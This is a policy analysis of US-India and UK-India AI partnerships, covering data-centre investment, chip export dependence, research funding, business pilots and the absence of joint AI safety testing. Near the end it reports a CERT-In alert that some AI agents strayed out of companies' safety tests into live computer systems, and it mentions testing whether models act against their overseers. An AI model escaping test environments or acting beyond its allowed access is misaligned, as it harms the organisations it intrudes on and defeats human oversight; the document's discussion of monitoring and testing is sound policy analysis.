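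The Indian and US governments intend to enable investment in "next-generation data centres" and to cooperate on access to advanced processors, according to NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order*. The TRUST statement used nearly the same wording a year earlier, in 2025. NDTV's detailed account includes no sum of money, number of processors or deadline, although the 2025 statement did include a deadline.

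Nine months later Trump put even the general aim in doubt. At a news conference on 20 November 2026 he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or starting date, did not mention India, and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. The tax may never be imposed, but it would fall on the investment that he and Modi made the "central pillar" of TRUST.

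### How much should India depend on American suppliers?

The episode supports Indians who worry about relying on American technology. Within two years, one administration decided to ration India's processors, the next dropped the plan, and its president then threatened the companies building India's data centres. India had no control over these decisions. Konark Bhandari, who co-wrote the long assessment of iCET, argues in his Carnegie India article *Build, Not Buy* that Indians should think beyond the applications they can build "on someone else's infrastructure".

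American officials reply that their exports make other countries more independent. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the US delegation offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" at the February summit. By this reasoning, a country that owns American hardware and runs it at home controls its own data and services. SCSP similarly argues that cooperation strengthens both countries' autonomy because each fills gaps in the other's capabilities.

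Krishnan said around the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 that India is "not over-dependent on any one geography" (South Asian Herald, 2026). That is hard to accept for AI processors, since the only serious alternatives to American designs are Chinese, and India is unlikely to want those.

The American reply is stronger for AI models than for processors. Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported that many Indian developers build on American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Washington cannot take back a copy already on an Indian server, but the participants wanted a formal assurance that export controls would not apply to such models. The November 2026 rule helps because BIS removed the 2025 category for controlling model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although that category had covered closed models. Processors already in India will keep working, but they age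 quickly, and India needs a continuing supply of new ones to keep up, which American rules can interrupt at any time.

### Research money

Funding for joint research is small compared with the cost of data centres. In September 2024 Biden and Modi welcomed 11 awards from the US National Science Foundation and India's science department, worth just over $5 million in total, for work on subjects such as machine learning and connected vehicles. Another 12 awards, with India's IT ministry, totalled almost $10 million and covered semiconductors, communications and transport, according to the White House's *United States and India Continue to Expand Comprehensive and Global Strategic Partnership* (2024). The average award was about $650,000, and only some of the projects involved AI. At roughly $30,000 per H100 processor, the money for all 23 awards would have bought about 500.

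According to PMIndia, the same leaders set a target of raising up to about $90 million in government funding over five years for a US-India Global Challenges Institute, which would link universities in the two countries.

TRUST added a partnership between the National Science Foundation and India's new research funding body, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, but Trump and Modi did not say how much funding it would receive. A TRUST Fellowship followed in September 2026. SCSP wants a more commercial arrangement, modelled on a US-Israeli foundation that funds joint projects by companies. This would suit the partnership, since companies already do most of the AI work between the two countries.

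The most ambitious and least detailed research plan is an accelerator to develop "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The leaders of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) agreed on it in Manila on 17 November 2026. Three days later, Trump said that American participation would be limited and that he wanted the technology developed in the United States, according to IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026). He did not explain how the four countries would divide the work or what research the United States would share. On those terms, it is difficult to see what India would contribute or receive.

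### The British pilots

Britain and India have chosen more modest projects. Apart from the UK–India Joint Centre for AI, their newest joint project is the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, which pairs British AI companies that already have a product with Indian companies willing to try it. On 3 December 2026, as the British AI minister arrived in India, the UK government announced four winners of a competition for places in the accelerator (Cabinet Office, *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*, 2026).

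| British company | Indian partner | What they will try |
|---|---|---|
| Disseqt AI | CRED, a financial technology company | Stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents |
| Exception | Infosys | AI agents for regulated industries such as finance |
| Vortex IQ | HCL Technology | Finding income a company has earned but failed to collect |
| Network Science | HCL Technology | Connecting more than 100 business systems to several AI models |

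The Disseqt pilot is in AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as intended and stays within its limits. An AI agent can take actions such as sending messages or changing records, so a mistake at a company like CRED could affect customers' money before anyone noticed. Stress-testing means giving the agent difficult or misleading tasks before it goes into use, and monitoring means watching what it does afterwards. If the pilot works, CRED will have a better way to supervise its agents, and Disseqt will have a well-known Indian customer as a reference.

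The Cabinet Office did not give a budget, a length or a measure of success for any of the pilots, and the Indian partners may decide not to buy anything when they end. The accelerator does name the companies and what each pair will test, which is more detail than the US-India roadmap contains. The British and Indian governments also launched a student hackathon with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media company, with cash prizes and internships. Applications open in 2027.

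## What the partnerships commit to on AI safety

Governments use "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" to describe several different aims, so a promise of safe AI can mean less than it seems to. Three aims appear in the texts of iCET, TRUST and the TSI.

Technology security means keeping chips, AI models and know-how from thieves and rival states, usually through export licences. Responsible AI means using AI fairly and accountably, for example by checking that a bank's lending model does not reject women more often than men with the same finances. AI safety means preventing serious harm from the models themselves. Testers might check whether a new model can act against the instructions of the people in charge of it, break into a power grid's computers or help someone make a biological weapon.

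The seven main texts contain plenty on technology security and responsible AI, but almost nothing on AI safety. These aims need different work, since guarding a model's weights does not make it fair, and a fair model may still be very good at hacking.

| Text | Technology security | Responsible AI | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCET launch, January 2023 | A general wish for a "secure technology ecosystem" | Standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, in line with democratic values | None |
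| Biden and Modi, June 2023 | Regular talks on export controls | Joint work on trustworthy and responsible AI, and against discrimination and bias | "Significant risks" acknowledged, but no action on severe ones |
| iCET review, June 2024 | Stopping leaks of sensitive technology to "countries of concern" | Technology in line with democratic values and human rights | None |
| TSI, July 2024 | Secure telecoms and chips, nothing specific to AI | Compatible governance frameworks, bias challenges and conference, Centre for Responsible AI | A welcome for the 2023 AI Safety Summit |
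| Biden and Modi, September 2024 | Technology security, through the export-control talks | Responsible use of digital technology in Asia and Africa | None |
| Last iCET meeting, January 2025 | Matching protections as AI technology spreads | "Trustworthy" development, without details | "Safe" development, without details |
| TRUST, February 2025 | Protection of sensitive technology, trusted suppliers | None | None |

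### The American texts

In January 2023 the Indian and US governments promised to coordinate on "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI", according to the White House. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, can measure dangerous abilities as well as fairness, so the promise left room for safety work. But the governments did not specify what the benchmarks should measure, and they wanted them "aligned with democratic values", which suggests a focus on responsible AI. No government had yet opened an AI safety institute, so it would be unfair to expect much more.

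Biden and Modi went a little further that June. Their joint statement acknowledged "profound opportunities and significant risks" in AI, though the only risks it specified were discrimination and bias. They promised to work together on "trustworthy and responsible AI", including generative AI, which produces text and images. The White House fact sheet issued with the statement included one concrete example, a Center for Responsible AI that Google was helping to set up at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university in Chennai. No government body was involved in that arrangement.

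Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. India, the United States, the United Kingdom, 25 other countries and the European Union agreed there that advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The US-India partnership did not act on that agreement at its first big chance, the iCET review of June 2024. The AI items in the White House fact sheet were a competition for AI and quantum projects and an Indian computing centre's membership of an American information-sharing group. Elsewhere, the two countries celebrated a military AI product that combines information for commanders. On security, they resolved to keep "sensitive and dual-use technologies" (dual-use meaning both civilian and military) away from hostile countries.

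The leaders' fact sheet that the White House published in September 2024 is similar. Biden and Modi welcomed research awards and an agreement to run IBM's AI platform on an Indian supercomputer. They also launched a partnership to promote the "responsible use of emerging digital technologies" in Asia and Africa. Those technologies could include AI, but the fact sheet does not mention tests of AI models.

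The last iCET meeting, in January 2025, came closest to a commitment on AI safety. According to the White House, Sullivan and Doval's list of new collaboration included "promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI". American officials may have had model testing in mind, since the phrase echoed the title of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. However, the phrase is the second half of an item on using AI for national security, and the item before it is about investment and protecting AI technology as it spreads. The two advisers did not name a test, an institute or a date. Two weeks later Trump took office and revoked Biden's order.

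The phrase no longer appeared in TRUST. In the statement on narendramodi.in, Trump and Modi instead promised to address "the protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies" and to reduce regulatory barriers. These controls guard AI against theft and misuse by rivals, but would do nothing about a dangerous model held by its rightful owner. The AI Opportunity Partnership of February 2026 likewise emphasized regulation that encourages innovation.

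Governments can test AI models for safety even when they regulate lightly. The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and let it continue testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. India and the United States could cooperate on such tests without either country passing a law, but they have not promised to do so.

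### The British text

The TSI has more on the risks of AI than any of the American texts, but most of this material concerns bias. It does not make model testing a priority, even though Britain organised the Bletchley summit and opened the first national AI safety institute.

In the factsheet, the UK and India say they will work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and make their AI governance frameworks more compatible. Compatibility would help companies that sell the same AI product in both countries. For example, if Indian regulators accepted a British company's existing records of how it tested its model, the company would not have to repeat the work. Regulators could accept safety tests in the same way, but in 2024 neither country had a general AI law that required them.

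The plans on bias are much more detailed. The two sides promised joint challenges to detect bias in algorithms, a platform for developing and testing remedies, and a conference. They also wanted to teach researchers, officials and people in industry to find and correct bias. The factsheet gives no date or budget for any of these plans.

Some of this could help with AI safety, because testers in both fields put many questions to a model and measure its answers. But bias testing relies on people who know about caste, gender or language in the country concerned, and a bias platform would not supply the biologists, secure premises and developer access needed to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

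The only reference to AI safety in the narrow sense is a sentence in which the two governments "welcome the outcomes" of the Bletchley summit. They also welcome the outcomes of a summit India hosted for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible AI. Neither statement commits them to any action, but they did promise to work together more closely in the Global Partnership, the G20 and the United Nations, so they apparently saw global AI governance as a matter for multilateral bodies.

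### From the Centre for Responsible AI to the Joint Centre for AI

The TSI's most promising AI project was a joint Centre for Responsible AI, with British and Indian experts from universities and industry. In July 2024 it was still some way from being set up. IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the universities of Southampton and Oxford were working on the idea, and the governments wanted "specific outcome-orientated recommendations" from them as a basis for the centre.

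Starmer and Modi announced the UK–India Joint Centre for AI during Starmer's visit to Mumbai in October 2025. It covers health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology (designing cells and organisms for practical uses). Its name no longer included the word "responsible", but the leaders still wanted it to work on responsible and trustworthy AI. They announced no budget for it, although a telecoms centre announced at the same time was to receive at least £24 million.

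The four universities are the obvious partners, but it is not clear which of them have a formal role, and no joint project by the centre seems to be public. When the Cabinet Office described the technology partnership in December 2026, it highlighted a student hackathon and the four business pilots, including one in AI assurance, but did not mention the centre. That is a poor sign more than a year after the centre's launch, though universities often need that long to agree on staff and money.

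Even a busy centre might do little for AI safety. The centre could matter most in engineering biology, because an AI model that helps design useful organisms might also help design harmful ones. Its researchers could study how to prevent that, but neither government has said they will.

### Links between the safety institutes

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, six months after the TSI's launch. It works as a hub for universities and other partner organisations, unlike the British institute, which employs its own large team of testers. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

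There appears to be no public record of an agreement, joint test or staff exchange between India's institute and the British or American one. The United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with ten founding members, which included the United Kingdom but not India. Officials may talk privately, but governments normally like to announce agreements between institutes.

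Britain's relationship with Canada is a useful comparison. The two countries announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, two months before the TSI, and renewed it in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two institutes will:

- hold regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do, the risks they create and how to test them
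- explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests
- work on common AI security standards that both countries can recognise

The governments will also share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. India is not a member, so it would need another secure channel for the most sensitive results. The rest of the list does not depend on the alliance, and some of it is inexpensive. For example, sending a few Indian researchers to the British institute for six months would cost less than many trade missions.

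In 2024, the difference between the two agreements had a simple explanation, as India had no AI safety institute for Britain to work with. India announced one in January 2025, which weakens that explanation, but it may still apply. An October 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), described such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. The headline suggests that the author does not think the body announced in 2025 does this yet.

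### The talks on Project Glasswing

India's most important recent talks with the United States about a powerful AI model concerned access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos. The model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the project lets these organisations fix them before attackers can exploit them. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners. Anthropic restricts access to the model because criminals could use the same ability to break into systems.

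A few Indian organisations, whose names are not public, had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, but the Indian government did not. On 3 July, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said India was talking to its "American counterparts" about joining Glasswing so that it could "stress-test our systems", referring to critical digital infrastructure, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

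India was already testing such systems with other models, and Krishnan estimated that these could do 60 to 70 percent of the job. Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the same figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the other models offered, so the number is best treated as a rough guess. The remaining 30 to 40 percent could matter a lot, since attackers need only one weakness that the defenders have overlooked.

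Anthropic could not settle the matter alone, because American export restrictions were also an obstacle. Krishnan had raised a related worry in Washington in June, asking for assurances that the United States would not suddenly cut off advanced models that India had built into its public services, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Indian officials were satisfied with the response, and *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reported the Indian government's account that the United States had pledged continued access. But on 30 June American approvals were still in progress. Under Secretary Helberg favoured a gradual release of models to trusted partners, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

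By early November CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Ministry sources said the agency would try out the model slowly and carefully, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It is not clear how much the talks between the governments contributed, but India got what it had asked for within about four months, which is fast for these partnerships.

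CERT-In's use of Mythos is a real gain for India's cybersecurity but is only loosely related to AI safety, because the agency is using the model to test Indian software, while a safety institute would test the model itself. The two overlap slightly at the start, since CERT-In wants to understand the model's capabilities and risks before using it more widely. But CERT-In is deciding how India should use the model, and nothing suggests that it has a say in whether Anthropic releases the next one, or on what conditions.

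### Should the partnerships cover model testing?

Narayan, the British AI minister, has come closest to asking for this. In Delhi on 3 December 2026, he named AI security as a priority for work with India, alongside chips and the use of AI, according to Webindia123. He thought the two countries trusted each other enough to "do a lot more together". Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, so when a British minister says "AI security", the term can include AI safety as well as defence against hackers. Narayan had warned in October about AI-driven cyberattacks and the serious consequences that autonomous AI systems could have, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). In Delhi he did not propose a joint test or an agreement between institutes, and his phrase "a lot more" suggests that the two countries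 have not done much together so far.

The Hindustan Times opinion article argues from the Indian side that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". This is an argument for an Indian institute, and a new institute would benefit from foreign partners. Developers in California already give the British and American institutes early access to their models, and those institutes have spent years learning how to test them. India could offer knowledge in return, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Bengali, and Indian testers are well placed to find such failures.

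In October 2026, CERT-In warned about AI agents that had got into live computer systems. Criminals were running some of them, but others had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). The affected organisations learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies told them, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). India therefore has a direct interest in how foreign companies test their models, and at present it depends on those companies to report their own accidents.

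Others would put model testing in multilateral bodies. The TSI took this approach, as India and the United States had in March 2024, when they joined dozens of countries in backing a UN resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Narayan also supports a multilateral approach to technical standards. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on standards that enforce limits on AI, and Narayan thinks Britain and India can lead that effort. Shared standards make sense because people all over the world use the same few models, and developers would find one set of standards much easier to meet than twenty.

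But somebody still has to carry out the tests that standards require, and the results can be dangerous in the wrong hands. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power grid would help anyone who wanted to do the same. No Western government would share it with the whole G20, which includes China and Russia. The G20 is therefore a suitable place to set general standards, but joint testing works better between pairs or small groups of countries that trust each other. The two approaches are compatible, and Narayan's own proposals combine them.

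Another objection is that India has more urgent priorities. Krishnan's main concern in Washington was reliable access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he told reporters. The IT ministry is also wary of strict general rules. Its sources told PTI, the news agency behind the Free Press Journal report, that regulators of high-risk sectors should take the lead, because if the ministry "gets tight, it affects everyone". India's telecoms regulator had just proposed that phone companies set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents. This approach covers how Indian companies use AI but leaves testing the underlying models to others.

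That order of priorities is reasonable for a country that builds few of the most advanced models, but it is a weak argument against joint testing. The ministry is itself preparing a consultation paper that covers AI safety, and a country that wants to use foreign models in its hospitals and public services needs to know how they fail. Testing might also help India gain access, because Helberg wants to release powerful models gradually to trusted partners, and an Indian institute that could examine such a model securely would make India easier to trust.

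India's capacity is probably the bigger obstacle. Britain can lend people and methods, but India needs its own team to work with them. The TSI already includes a technology dialogue between the two ministries responsible for AI, so they could start by exchanging staff without negotiating a new agreement.
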